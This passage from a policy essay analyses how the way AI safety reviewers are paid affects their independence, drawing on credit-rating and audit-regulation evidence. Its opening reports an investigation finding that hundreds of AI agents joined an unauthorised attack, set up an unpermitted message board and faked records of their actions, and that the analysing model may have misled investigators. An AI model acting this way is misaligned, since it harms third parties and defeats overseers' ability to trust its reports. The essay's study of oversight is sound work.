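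The investigators needed the credits because there was so much evidence. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The investigators used other AI agents to search this material and summarise what they found. OpenAI eventually let them process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit. The investigators said that an investigation like theirs would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

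The investigators used the credits to analyse OpenAI's own incident, so the credits were not spare income. METR could probably have paid for them itself, since $400,000 is less than 0.6% of its recent commitments. But the investigators needed OpenAI's cooperation to get the transcripts and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions on cybersecurity work, which they called crucial.

Free credits may also have influenced the findings by affecting which model the investigators used. They relied on Sol to analyse the transcripts, but about 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running on Sol. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and worried that its summaries were too charitable. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. An investigator with enough money could use a rival company's model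 instead, but OpenAI would have to agree to share confidential transcripts with that company.

OpenAI also had considerable control over the terms. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was reasonable, and the answer was largely yes, because an estimated 30–40% of the programs in the test were impossible to break into by the intended method, which encouraged agents to look for ways to cheat. But it also directed attention to a cause outside the model. The agreement excluded the questions of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective.

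OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the discussion site LessWrong complained that OpenAI had set "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents.

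Despite these limits, the report was critical. It found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, that agents had realised it was unethical and outside their task, and that around 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions. The investigators had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them far more complete data, which led them to revise the report substantially and improve it.

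Refusing payment may have made it easier to publish such findings. However, Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, and OpenAI had much to gain from an account that people would believe, so the case is weak evidence of whether an unpaid reviewer would risk losing its access to reveal a serious problem known only to the developer.

### When bond issuers started to pay

Nobody appears to have compared the findings of paid and unpaid AI reviewers on the same question. The closest evidence comes from credit ratings. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade how likely companies are to repay their bonds. The agencies originally sold these ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in 1974. This issuer-pays arrangement resembles a developer paying for an evaluation of its own model.

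*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the gap between the two dates to measure the effect of S&P's switch. It compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout this period, so if S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's after 1974, a change in the economy was unlikely to be the reason.

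| Period | Who paid Moody's | Who paid S&P | S&P's ratings relative to Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before S&P's switch in 1974 | Issuers | Investors | Lower |
| After the switch | Issuers | Issuers | No significant difference |

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, meaning those from which it could expect higher fees or those of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from leniency. A general change in S&P's methods is therefore a less convincing explanation. However, the study measured how generous the ratings were, and higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. S&P might have been too strict before 1974, or issuers might have shared more information once they became its clients.

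Xia (2014) studied the opposite change in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, gradually began rating companies that S&P already rated. Xia compared the quality of S&P's ratings for each company before and after Egan-Jones began covering it. S&P's ratings came to respond more to the company's credit risk, and changes in them carried more information. Xia argues that S&P worried more about its reputation once investors could compare its ratings with those of an agency that issuers did not pay.

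Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so it is harder to be sure that its arrival caused the improvement. Becker and Milbourn's findings in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) suggest that competition alone would not have been enough. They examined the growth of Fitch, a third large agency that charged issuers. As Fitch expanded, the ratings from S&P and Moody's rose and became worse at predicting default. Competition seems to have helped only when the new agency had different customers.

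For AI, this suggests that a donor-funded reviewer could improve the work of developer-paid reviewers, as long as their assessments overlap enough for the donor-funded reviewer to expose lenient findings. Adding a second developer-paid reviewer might help less, particularly if the developer could give the next contract to whichever one was more lenient.

AI auditing differs from credit rating in two important ways. Egan-Jones could rate a company from its published accounts without the company's help, whereas an AI developer could withhold its unreleased models from a reviewer it did not pay. Researchers can also check ratings against later defaults, but AI catastrophes are too rare for a similar check on reviewers who say that a model is safe.

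Reviewers would also have difficulty finding an equivalent of the investors who pay for ratings. Insurers or large business customers might want to buy an independent assessment, but a reviewer may not be free to sell one. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, reviewers can reuse their work for research and education only if the use is noncommercial and OpenAI approves it. Even without this restriction, few customers would pay for a report they could read for free, and keeping the report private would deprive everyone else of its warnings.

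Developers could run a comparison like Jiang, Stanford and Xie's by giving the same model, access and question to a reviewer they pay and one funded by donors. OpenAI's testing of GPT-5 did not allow this comparison because METR and SecureBio tested different abilities.

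## Staged payments, vesting and deferred pay

An auditor paid after it has made its findings can face very different pressure from one paid the same fee beforehand. If the developer can withhold the final payment, an auditor with bad news risks losing part of its current fee as well as future work. Delayed pay can also make an auditor more honest, but this depends heavily on who decides whether to release the money.

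### Six forms of pay

Suppose a developer agrees to pay $600,000 for a six-month review, and the reviewer finds a serious problem just before the end. The table shows how much of its pay the reviewer could then lose, not counting future contracts.

| Form of pay | Terms in the example | Who decides on release | Pay at risk after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee in advance | $600,000 before the work starts | Nobody, because the reviewer already has the money | None |
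| Instalments on delivery | $200,000 at the start, $200,000 after testing and $200,000 with the report | Nobody, as long as the reviewer delivers | None, unless the developer can end the contract early |
| Instalments on acceptance | The same amounts, each due when the developer accepts the work | The developer | $200,000 |
| Holdback | $300,000 during the review and $300,000 two years later | Whoever the contract names | Up to $300,000 |
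| Clawback | $600,000 during the review, repayable if the work proves faulty | Whoever judges the work, such as a court or arbitrator | Up to $600,000 |
| Vesting shares | Shares worth $600,000, gained monthly over two years | The developer, if it can end the engagement | $450,000 in shares that have not yet vested |

An advance fee gives the reviewer the most freedom but leaves the developer with little protection against careless work. Instalments on delivery are a reasonable compromise when both sides can check whether the reviewer has delivered, for example because the contract lists the required tests. They are less safe if the developer can cancel at any time, because it could end the review after seeing alarming results in the first round of testing and withhold the remaining instalments.

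A developer that dislikes a safety review could use an acceptance clause to call the work incomplete and withhold payment. Such clauses make sense in many other contracts, such as software orders, where the buyer wants to know that the product works before paying the full price. A safety review, however, is an opinion about the buyer. Suppose an adverse report makes the developer 50 percentage points more likely to reject the work. With $200,000 outstanding, an adverse report would increase the reviewer's expected loss by $100,000, as much as the bonus for a clean report in the earlier example. The developer could create the same pressure as a bonus without mentioning the findings in the contract. To prevent this, the two sides could agree that the developer may object only if the reviewer skipped an agreed test, and must do so within ten days.

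If a payment is due on the day a model launches, the reviewer will wait longer for its money if its report delays the launch, and may never receive it if the developer abandons the model. Making the payment due on a fixed calendar date avoids this problem.

A clawback works only if the reviewer still has money to return. A small nonprofit that has spent its fee on salaries might close before it could repay $600,000. The threat of a clawback could still frighten it, because defending against even a weak claim would be expensive. A holdback is easier to enforce, since the reviewer has not yet received the money.

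### What AI contracts are known to contain

No AI review contract is publicly known to contain a holdback, a clawback or payments that depend on the developer's acceptance, and none is known to pay a reviewer in shares. This is weak evidence that developers avoid such terms, because hardly any payment clauses are public.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 include no payment schedule. OpenAI promises that no payment depends on the results, which rules out an explicit bonus for a clean report. Outsiders cannot tell whether the promise would also stop OpenAI from withholding an instalment because it considered a critical report unfinished. Apollo Research refuses pay that depends on the outcome of its work, but it does not publish when its clients pay or what they must approve first.

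Some reviewers charge no fee that a developer could delay. AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, took no compensation for an audit involving Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but accepts credits for using models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. A developer that issues credits monthly can cut off a critical reviewer sooner than one that provides a year's supply at the start.

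Developers can also grant access in stages. NDTV reported that SecureBio published a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report and then began reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next one. No report suggests that Anthropic has used the prospect of better terms after this review to influence SecureBio's findings. The two sides could reduce the pressure on SecureBio by writing down in advance what it must do to qualify for the next stage, such as meeting security requirements.

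### Why auditors may not take contingent fees

Financial regulators ban pay that depends on what an auditor finds. In the United States, Rule 3521 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a body Congress created after the Enron scandal, bans contingent fees for the auditors of listed companies. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Ethics and Independence Rules* (2006) contains the rule's text and the Board's reasons for adopting it.

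The Board defined a contingent fee as one where "no fee will be charged unless a specified finding or result is attained", or where the amount depends on the finding or result. An accounting firm is not independent of an audit client if it provides that client with any product or service on these terms, including work outside the audit.

Suppose, for example, that an accounting firm designs a plan to save a client $10 million in tax in return for 20% of the saving, then audits the accounts in which the saving appears. If the firm concludes that the plan is unlawful, it may lose its $2 million fee. The Board argued that such a fee aligns the auditor's economic interests with the client's, which is incompatible with the auditor's role. Fees fixed by courts or public authorities, such as those a bankruptcy court approves, are exempt as long as they do not depend on a finding or result.

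The Board also tried to close several ways around the ban:

- It does not matter who pays. An auditor that stands to gain when its client achieves a result has the same stake in that result if a third party provides the money.
- The ban covers payments to the accounting firm's affiliates. In 2002 a court had declined to find that KPMG broke the profession's own rule when it received a contingent royalty through an associated company. The Board said that its rule would treat such an arrangement as a breach of independence.
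- Refunds and other repayments count towards the fee. A client cannot pay the full price upfront and reserve the right to take some of it back after an unwelcome finding.
- A new name makes no difference. One accounting firm asked the Board to ban "value-added fees", which clients pay on top of the agreed price for work they consider valuable. The Board replied that any such fee that functions as a contingent fee is already banned.

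SEC staff went further on value-added fees, warning companies' audit committees (the board members who oversee the audit) against any understanding that a good result might bring more money, including "a wink and a nod". They also told committees to consider carefully whether even a completely voluntary payment could affect independence. Apollo's refusal of separate grants is meant to address the same risk.

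The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) has a narrower ban, in Article 4, on contingent fees for the statutory audit of listed companies, banks and insurers. It defines these as fees calculated on a predetermined basis relating to the outcome of a transaction or "the result of the work performed". The regulation also deals with dependence on a large client. If one client provides more than 15% of an auditor's total fees for three years in a row, the auditor must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. If the share stays above 15%, the committee must decide whether the auditor may continue, for at most two more years.

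Both definitions cover rewards for unfavourable findings as well as favourable ones. Software companies often pay bounties to people who find security flaws, and a developer could pay a reviewer $10,000 for each dangerous behaviour it discovers. This might make the reviewer search harder, but it would also encourage the reviewer to count doubtful cases and report one problem as several. Bounties are therefore better suited to finding individual flaws, which the developer can confirm for itself, than to deciding whether a model is safe overall.

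The effect of these bans on audit quality is hard to measure, because almost every auditor of a listed company is subject to one and there is no obvious comparison group. Inspectors still find breaches. In the PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Independence* (2024), contingent fees account for 1% of the written comments on independence in each year from 2021 to 2023. Breaches may be rare, or inspectors may seldom discover informal promises. The experiment by Moore and colleagues also suggests that a ban would not remove all bias, since agents on a flat fee still took their client's side in private valuations.

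American rules on unpaid bills matter more for a holdback. An auditor loses its independence if, when it issues this year's report, the client still owes it money for work done more than a year earlier. An auditor owed a large sum has a reason to keep the client solvent and cooperative. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that held back $300,000 of a reviewer's fee for two years could not commission another review from the same reviewer in the second year. Placing the money with a third party from the start would largely solve this, because the developer would no longer owe the reviewer.

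Regulators want auditors to have something to lose if they do bad work. The PCAOB has criticised contracts in which a client agreed to protect an auditor from liability for the auditor's own negligence. According to the SEC guidance it cites, such a promise removes or greatly weakens one of the main pressures on an auditor to be objective. In the model, such an indemnity lowers L, the reviewer's loss if a suppressed finding comes out, while a clawback for negligent work raises it.

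### Paying rating agencies that were not hired

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investment banks that bundled home loans into securities often sent the details to several rating agencies. Each agency reviewed the loans, discussed the structure of the deal and indicated what rating it would give, without pay. The bank then chose which agency to hire. This was in practice a contingent fee, because an agency earned nothing unless the bank liked its rating.

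New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, investigated the practice and reached agreements with Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch on 5 June 2008. The agencies would charge for their reviews whether or not the bank then hired them, according to the press release reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements* (2008). They would also disclose information about every deal that banks submitted for an initial review, so that investors could see when a bank had consulted one agency and then hired another. The agreements also required banks to give the agencies their findings from checking the loans, which the agencies had not been receiving.

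In The New York Sun's *Cuomo, Wall Street Agree On Mortgage Debt Overhaul*, Cuomo explained that the rating agencies had benefited financially when deals closed. If a bank disliked the way a review was going, it could try another agency. An early fee reduces what an agency loses when this happens. Suppose an agency charges $100,000 for the initial review and $500,000 for the final rating. If the bank leaves, a strict agency now keeps $100,000 instead of nothing, but it still loses $500,000. To make the agency indifferent on this deal, the bank would have to pay the whole $600,000 whether or not the rating was published, and even then the agency would want the bank's next deal.

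The agreement was also temporary and narrow. According to Asset Securitization Report's *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement*, it ran for 42 months, gave the agencies six months to make the changes and covered only securities backed by riskier, non-prime mortgages. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, welcomed it in a statement (SEC, 2008). In *Cuomo, Rating Agencies Announce Agreement on RMBS; Will Rate Lenders*, Jackson (2008) reported an unnamed fund manager's view that reform was necessary, but that this deal let the agencies earn more while escaping responsibility for past misconduct. Rhode's *Talk is cheap* reported that some critics thought the agreement missed the main problem, which was that the agencies depended on payment for their ratings at all.

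There seems to be no good evidence on whether the agreement made ratings more accurate. Banks had almost stopped issuing non-prime mortgage securities by the time it took effect, so there were few new ratings to study. Investors had also become much more suspicious of such securities, and the agencies were under intense public scrutiny, so even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to the new fees.

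The theoretical case for advance payment is clearer. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) models a market in which agencies can inflate ratings to win business, issuers can choose to buy only the most favourable rating, and some investors take ratings at face value. In this model, two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a single agency with the same rating policy, because competition lets issuers shop around.

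Bolton and colleagues recommended both that issuers pay before an agency proposes a rating and that the public see every rating an agency produces. Advance payment removes the agency's immediate reason to inflate the rating, since it already has the fee. Disclosure stops the issuer from paying several agencies and hiding the ratings it dislikes.

The second measure matters even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw that a careful reviewer has a 20% chance of missing. If a developer pays three reviewers in advance and their mistakes are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one will miss the flaw. A developer that could publish only the most favorable report would therefore have an honest but misleading one to publish almost half the time. Cuomo's agreement only partly addressed this problem. The agencies promised information about the deals they had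 reviewed, but the announcement did not mention publishing the preliminary ratings.

These results come from a model of bond ratings, and AI reviewers do not usually compete by offering a preliminary verdict. But a developer could talk informally with several reviewers, learn which methods each would use and hire the one whose tests looked easiest to pass. Paying all of them for this early work would help cover their costs, but the developer could still choose a reviewer this way. If it published a list of the reviewers it had consulted, others could at least ask why it rejected some of them.

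### Shares and vesting

Young companies often pay advisers in shares because they have little cash. A typical adviser's grant vests monthly over about two years, while an employee's usually takes four. These grants are meant to keep people working for the company and to reward them when it succeeds, and both effects are undesirable when the recipient is reviewing the company.

In the table's example, after six months the reviewer has vested shares worth $150,000 and another $450,000 still to vest. If it publishes a finding that cuts the developer's value by 10%, it loses $15,000 on its vested shares. If the developer also ends the engagement, the reviewer loses the other $450,000. Vesting creates far more pressure not to publish than the fall in the share price does. But removing the vesting schedule would not remove the conflict of interest, because a reviewer that owned all its shares from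 the start would still lose $60,000 by publishing, and would gain from anything that made the developer more valuable, including an early launch.

A company can sometimes keep control over shares after they vest. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened in its exit documents to take away departing employees' vested equity if they refused to sign agreements that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, refused to sign and said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company released former employees from the promise.

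The people affected were employees, and there is no sign that OpenAI offered outside reviewers similar terms. But the case shows that a company can discourage criticism by threatening to take away pay that people have already earned, even if it never does so. Shares in a private company are especially useful for this because the shareholder often needs the company's cooperation to sell them.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* also reported Anthropic's ban on evaluators holding its shares. The ban is simple to apply to direct holdings, but indirect ones are harder to avoid. Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic, so anyone with an ordinary stock market fund has a very small stake in its success. A workable rule would have to exempt such holdings below a set limit. It would also need to cover shares in rival developers, which could give an evaluator a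 reason to be harsh.

Some people have avoided or given up financial interests themselves. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, became a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI for a symbolic $1 salary and no equity. He also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI security tools and testing. In 2024 his nonprofit was backing a California bill that would have required audits of developers' safety practices, and critics pointed out that Gray Swan could profit from it. Hendrycks announced that he would give up his stake.

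Refusing equity at the start is cleaner than giving it up later, because nobody has to wonder whether the stake influenced earlier decisions. Neither step removes every interest. An adviser who earns $1 may still value the role's access and influence, and a founder who has given up his shares may still care how the company does.

A developer can also own part of its reviewer. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, led the round. Goodfire now monitors training runs for OpenAI, so OpenAI has hired a company in which its main rival owns a small stake. This gives OpenAI little reason to expect lenient treatment, but it might worry about confidential information reaching a competitor. The conflict would be more obvious if Goodfire reviewed Anthropic's models. An investor can influence a company through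 board seats, future funding or a possible sale, though $1 million of a $50 million round probably buys little influence. Apollo's ban on investments from the organisations it evaluates would rule out such a stake.

Hugging Face may present a similar problem. NDTV reported that Anthropic was discussing an evaluator role with it in October 2026. Nvidia had confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face, and had earlier committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If both deals go through as announced, Hugging Face's evaluators would work for a company that owns part of Anthropic and sells it chips. As reported, Anthropic's condition covers shares that evaluators hold, but it is unclear whether Anthropic would apply it to an evaluator's parent company.

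### Deferred pay as a remedy

A reviewer has a reason to get its findings right if it will be paid only after the truth is known. Several economists and lawyers have proposed deferring pay in this way to improve credit ratings and restrain risk-taking in banks.

In *If You Misrate, Then You Lose*, Listokin and Taibleson (2010) proposed paying rating agencies with the debt they rate. Suppose an agency is owed $1 million and gives a bond a high rating that implies a price of $100, so it receives 10,000 bonds. If the bonds deserved a lower rating and were worth only $80 each, the agency has earned $800,000. Its loss grows with the size of the exaggeration. The agency has to keep the bonds until their quality becomes clear, since otherwise it could sell them to investors who believed its rating.

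Shares in an AI developer would work differently from bonds. A bond loses value when the borrower is likely to default, which is what a rating is meant to predict. The value of a developer's shares depends on its sales, its competitors and the speed of its launches, and might rise for years while the developer took serious risks. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would also fall on people outside the company, so the share price would not fully reflect it. A reviewer that owned shares before publishing its findings would have a direct reason to keep quiet about any risks it found.

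A holdback comes closer to rewarding good work, because the contract can link it to the quality of the review, but it is hard to decide how long to wait before paying it. In *Only Time Will Tell* (2021), Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp studied how to time pay in any job whose results appear slowly. Waiting reveals more about whether someone did good work, but most people would rather have money now, so an employer must offer more to make up for the delay. The best time to pay depends on how quickly useful information arrives, so there is little reason to wait ten years if most of it comes in the first.

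*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), by the same three economists, examines compulsory delays in pay. European regulators require banks to defer a large part of the bonuses of senior staff whose decisions create risk, usually for at least four years. In the economists' model, a moderate requirement reliably makes managers more careful only if they have good alternative job offers. Otherwise, the effect depends on how information emerges over time. Very strict requirements backfire because banks change the rest of the contract in ways that give managers weaker incentives. This is a theoretical result about bank employees, so AI developers can't use it to decide how long a holdback should last, but it is a good reason not to assume that longer is better.

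For AI, evidence that a review missed something may arrive soon. Another reviewer might test the same model within months, or outsiders might find the problem once the developer releases it. The attack on Hugging Face became public within days. But some failures could take years to appear, and a dangerous ability that nobody exploits might never be discovered. Holding back part of the fee would do little to improve the review of such risks unless someone repeated part of the work.

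Some evidence on clawbacks comes from executive pay. *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior* (Chan and colleagues, 2012) studied companies that chose to adopt rules for recovering executives' bonuses after accounting errors. These companies had to correct their published accounts less often afterwards, but because they chose to adopt the rules, other improvements in their management could explain some of this result. Chan and colleagues (2015) later found that managers at such companies had partly switched to another way of improving reported profits, by changing real business decisions such as how much to spend.

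A reviewer that could lose $300,000 for a statement that proved wrong might write a report too vague to be proved wrong. If the contract penalised missed problems but not false alarms, the reviewer might also exaggerate every danger. These risks are reasons to agree on clear questions before testing starts and to penalise careless errors whether they overstate or understate the danger.

### Who controls the holdback

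The hypothetical reviewer from the earlier model shows how much the choice of decision-maker matters. Candour costs this reviewer an expected $400,000. Suppose it would lose $500,000 in legal damages and other business if a suppressed finding came out. Its contract also includes a $300,000 holdback, which it loses if the finding comes out before the payment date.

If an independent party controls the holdback, exposure costs the reviewer $800,000 instead of $500,000. If the developer controls it, candour also becomes more costly. Assuming that bad news adds 50 percentage points to the risk that the developer refuses to pay it, the expected cost of candour rises by $150,000, to $550,000.

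| | 10% chance of exposure | 60% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty for hiding the problem, without a holdback | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected penalty for hiding the problem, with a holdback | $80,000 | $480,000 |
| Cost of candour if an independent party controls the holdback | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of candour if the developer controls the holdback | $550,000 | $550,000 |

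When exposure is unlikely, hiding the problem pays in every case, and the holdback adds only $30,000 to the expected penalty. At a 60% chance of exposure, an independent holdback makes reporting the problem the reviewer's best choice. It raises the expected penalty for hiding the problem from $300,000 to $480,000, which is more than the $400,000 cost of reporting it. If the developer controls the held-back money, the expected penalty stays below $400,000 and hiding the problem still pays.

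The general condition for honest reporting is an extension of the earlier one. If H is the holdback and r is the extra risk that the developer refuses to pay it after bad news, reporting pays at least as well as suppressing when:

**q × (L + H) ≥ (p_clean − p_adverse) × V + r × H**

The holdback adds q × H to the left-hand side and r × H to the right. Whatever its size, it therefore encourages honesty only when q is greater than r, that is, when exposure after suppression is more likely than the extra refusal after candour. In the example, a developer-controlled holdback does more harm than good whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. If an independent party controls the holdback and ignores whether the news is good or bad, r falls to zero and the holdback always helps at least a little.

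A developer might also choose not to enforce the penalty. If it benefited from a suppressed finding, it may prefer to pay the reviewer quietly rather than start a dispute about what both of them knew. The reviewer would then still bear the extra cost of reporting a problem but not the extra penalty for hiding one. At a 60% chance of exposure, reporting the problem would cost the reviewer $550,000, while hiding it would have an expected cost of $300,000.

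The payment date also affects how strongly a holdback deters concealment. Suppose the finding has a 60% chance of coming out eventually, but only a 30% chance of coming out before the reviewer collects its $300,000. The holdback then adds $90,000 to the expected penalty instead of $180,000. The total is $390,000, slightly less than the cost of candour, so even with an independent holdback the reviewer still does better financially by concealing the finding.

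Delayed payment can also cost the reviewer money. A reviewer that borrowed $300,000 for two years at 10% would pay $63,000 in interest. METR could probably afford to wait, given its recent donations, but a new reviewer with a few staff might have to turn down the work. The developer could instead pay the full cost of the review as it happens and place an additional $300,000 with a third party. The review would be more expensive, but the reviewer could pay its staff on time and would still have money at risk.

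The third party would need a criterion for releasing the money. It would be better to base this on whether the reviewer ran the agreed tests, kept accurate records and reported what it found, which a back-check could help to establish. Basing it on whether the reviewer's conclusion turned out to be right would be unfair, because catching a problem depends on luck as well as care. Even a perfect criterion would do little to reduce unconscious bias.

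Rules copied directly from financial auditing could interfere with deferred pay. The PCAOB's definition of a contingent fee includes refunds and repayments that make a fee depend on a finding or result, and the European Union's definition refers broadly to the result of the work performed. A ban on contingent fees should therefore cover a developer's right to withhold money after an unfavorable finding. A holdback that depends only on whether the reviewer followed agreed procedures arguably falls outside the ban, but the wording is unclear. A contingent-fee rule for AI reviewers could resolve this by allowing deferred pay when an independent party holds the money and the reviewer's conclusion doesn't affect its release.

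## Consulting and other business with the same developer

A reviewer that also sells a developer other services may have to judge its own work, such as a safeguard it helped to design. It may also soften a harsh finding to protect a consulting contract worth far more than the review.

An auditor that does other business with a developer may have to review its own work, or may want to protect its other fees, and either problem can occur without the other. A firm that designed a safeguard years ago may have no consulting fee left to lose, but it would have to admit a mistake if the safeguard failed. A firm that trains the developer's sales staff doesn't review its own work in the audit, but it wants to keep the training contract.

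The earlier model can include that contract. If W is the future profit from other business and d is the extra chance of losing it after an adverse report, honest reporting pays at least as well as suppressing when:

**q × L ≥ (p_clean − p_adverse) × V + d × W**

In the running example, reporting a problem honestly costs the reviewer an expected $400,000. Suppose the reviewer also has $20 million of consulting work with the developer, and an adverse report makes the developer 5 percentage points more likely to end it. This adds $1 million to the expected cost, bringing it to $1.4 million, so a small risk to a large contract can matter more than a large risk to the review itself. If a suppressed finding has a 10% chance of coming out, the reviewer must stand to lose at least $14 million from its exposure for honest reporting to make financial sense, up from $4 million without the consulting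 work.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models (attacking them to expose flaws), assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Embedded evaluators can also check whether Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments, so the role combines evaluation with auditing.

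Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. This is not a $1 billion fee, and neither company appears to have said how much Anthropic will pay Accenture. Anthropic says the investment will build capacity for this kind of evaluation, while Accenture refers more broadly to AI safety, which could include much other work.

Anthropic said it was paying for the evaluators directly because the work was important and urgent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term, as it had already proposed in June. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that neither source of money existed yet. Anthropic was unusually frank in admitting that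 its arrangement was second best. But pooled or government funding for the evaluators would not change Accenture's other business with Anthropic.

Accenture's business with Anthropic is substantial. In an earlier collaboration with Amazon's cloud division, the two companies planned to train more than 1,400 Accenture engineers to use Anthropic's models. On 9 December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a much larger partnership. About 30,000 Accenture staff would learn to use Claude, and tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Anthropic called its largest deployment. The companies also agreed to form a joint business group, design products for industries such as banking and healthcare, and invest together in a centre to develop more.

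Accenture confirmed that its deal with Anthropic would last three years but would not discuss the price (Szkutak, 2025, *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*). The two companies have since launched Cyber.AI, a security product that Accenture advertises alongside its other Claude services.

There seems to be no public figure for what Accenture earns from its work with Anthropic. The nearest is for a group of eight emerging AI and data partners, which presumably includes Anthropic. Accenture's revenue from this group more than doubled in the 2026 financial year, and new bookings more than tripled, according to NDTV Profit's *Why Is Accenture Betting On Palantir's Forward-Deployed Engineer Model?*

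Much of this money probably comes from other businesses that hire Accenture to help them use AI. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe, some of those businesses might cancel their projects. Accenture therefore has a reason to want favourable findings even if Anthropic would not punish it for bad ones.

When the evaluation agreement was announced, Marc Warner was both chief executive of Faculty and chief technology officer of Accenture, so the head of the evaluators was also a senior executive of a company that sells services based on Claude. Accenture had planned his appointment when it agreed to buy Faculty in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Warner told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, and that this makes independence and transparency critical.

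In mid-October Anthropic described its partnerships with evaluators other than METR as early-stage, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from evaluators it has not worked with before, according to The Indian Express. Faculty may be one of these evaluators, but its terms are not public. Its embedded team does not appear to have published any findings, so there is no evidence yet of how the conflict affects its work. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers had signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with developers, a condition Accenture does not meet.

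### The case for a large firm

Accenture is much less likely than a small reviewer to depend on one developer's fees. Even if Anthropic paid it the entire $1 billion in equal amounts over five years, the $200 million a year would be less than 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, which was $74.2 billion in its 2026 financial year (Das, 2026, *Accenture beats Q4 revenue guidance, projects 3-6% growth for FY27*). The $14 million loss needed in the example to make honesty more profitable would be about 0.02% of that revenue. Accenture has around 9,000 clients, and a scandal that put off even a few of them could cost it more than $14 million.

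Accenture could also afford to wait for a holdback or repay a fee after careless work. With about 110,000 AI and data specialists, it could expand an evaluation team much faster than METR. Faculty has tested models for other leading developers, according to Accenture. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models. That knowledge could help Accenture find problems that appear only in ordinary commercial use.

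Anthropic needs Accenture too, as a major customer that also brings its products to other businesses. If Anthropic dismissed the evaluators after a bad report, it would risk a dispute with Accenture, which gives the evaluators leverage that a small nonprofit lacks.

But the size of the parent company may matter less than how much the team that writes the report depends on the client. Reynolds and Francis made this point about the local offices of audit firms. Faculty had about 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it, so $200 million a year would be $500,000 per employee. Faculty could depend heavily on Anthropic even though Accenture did not. Accenture's reputation may also be a weaker safeguard than an auditor's, because most of its clients hire it to get technology working and might not leave over a lenient safety review of a product they use.

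Choosing another large firm might not avoid the conflict. PwC (2026), one of the Big Four accounting firms, announced in May that it would train and certify 30,000 staff on Claude and set up a joint centre with Anthropic. Accenture describes itself as the leading partner of the top three AI developers, so it could face similar conflicts if it evaluated Anthropic's rivals.

### Enron and the rules that followed

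Enron, the American energy company, paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for consulting, tax advice and other work. A committee of Enron's board later found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on deals involving LJM and Chewco, partnerships that Enron used to improve its reported results. Andersen then audited accounts that reflected the deals it had advised on.

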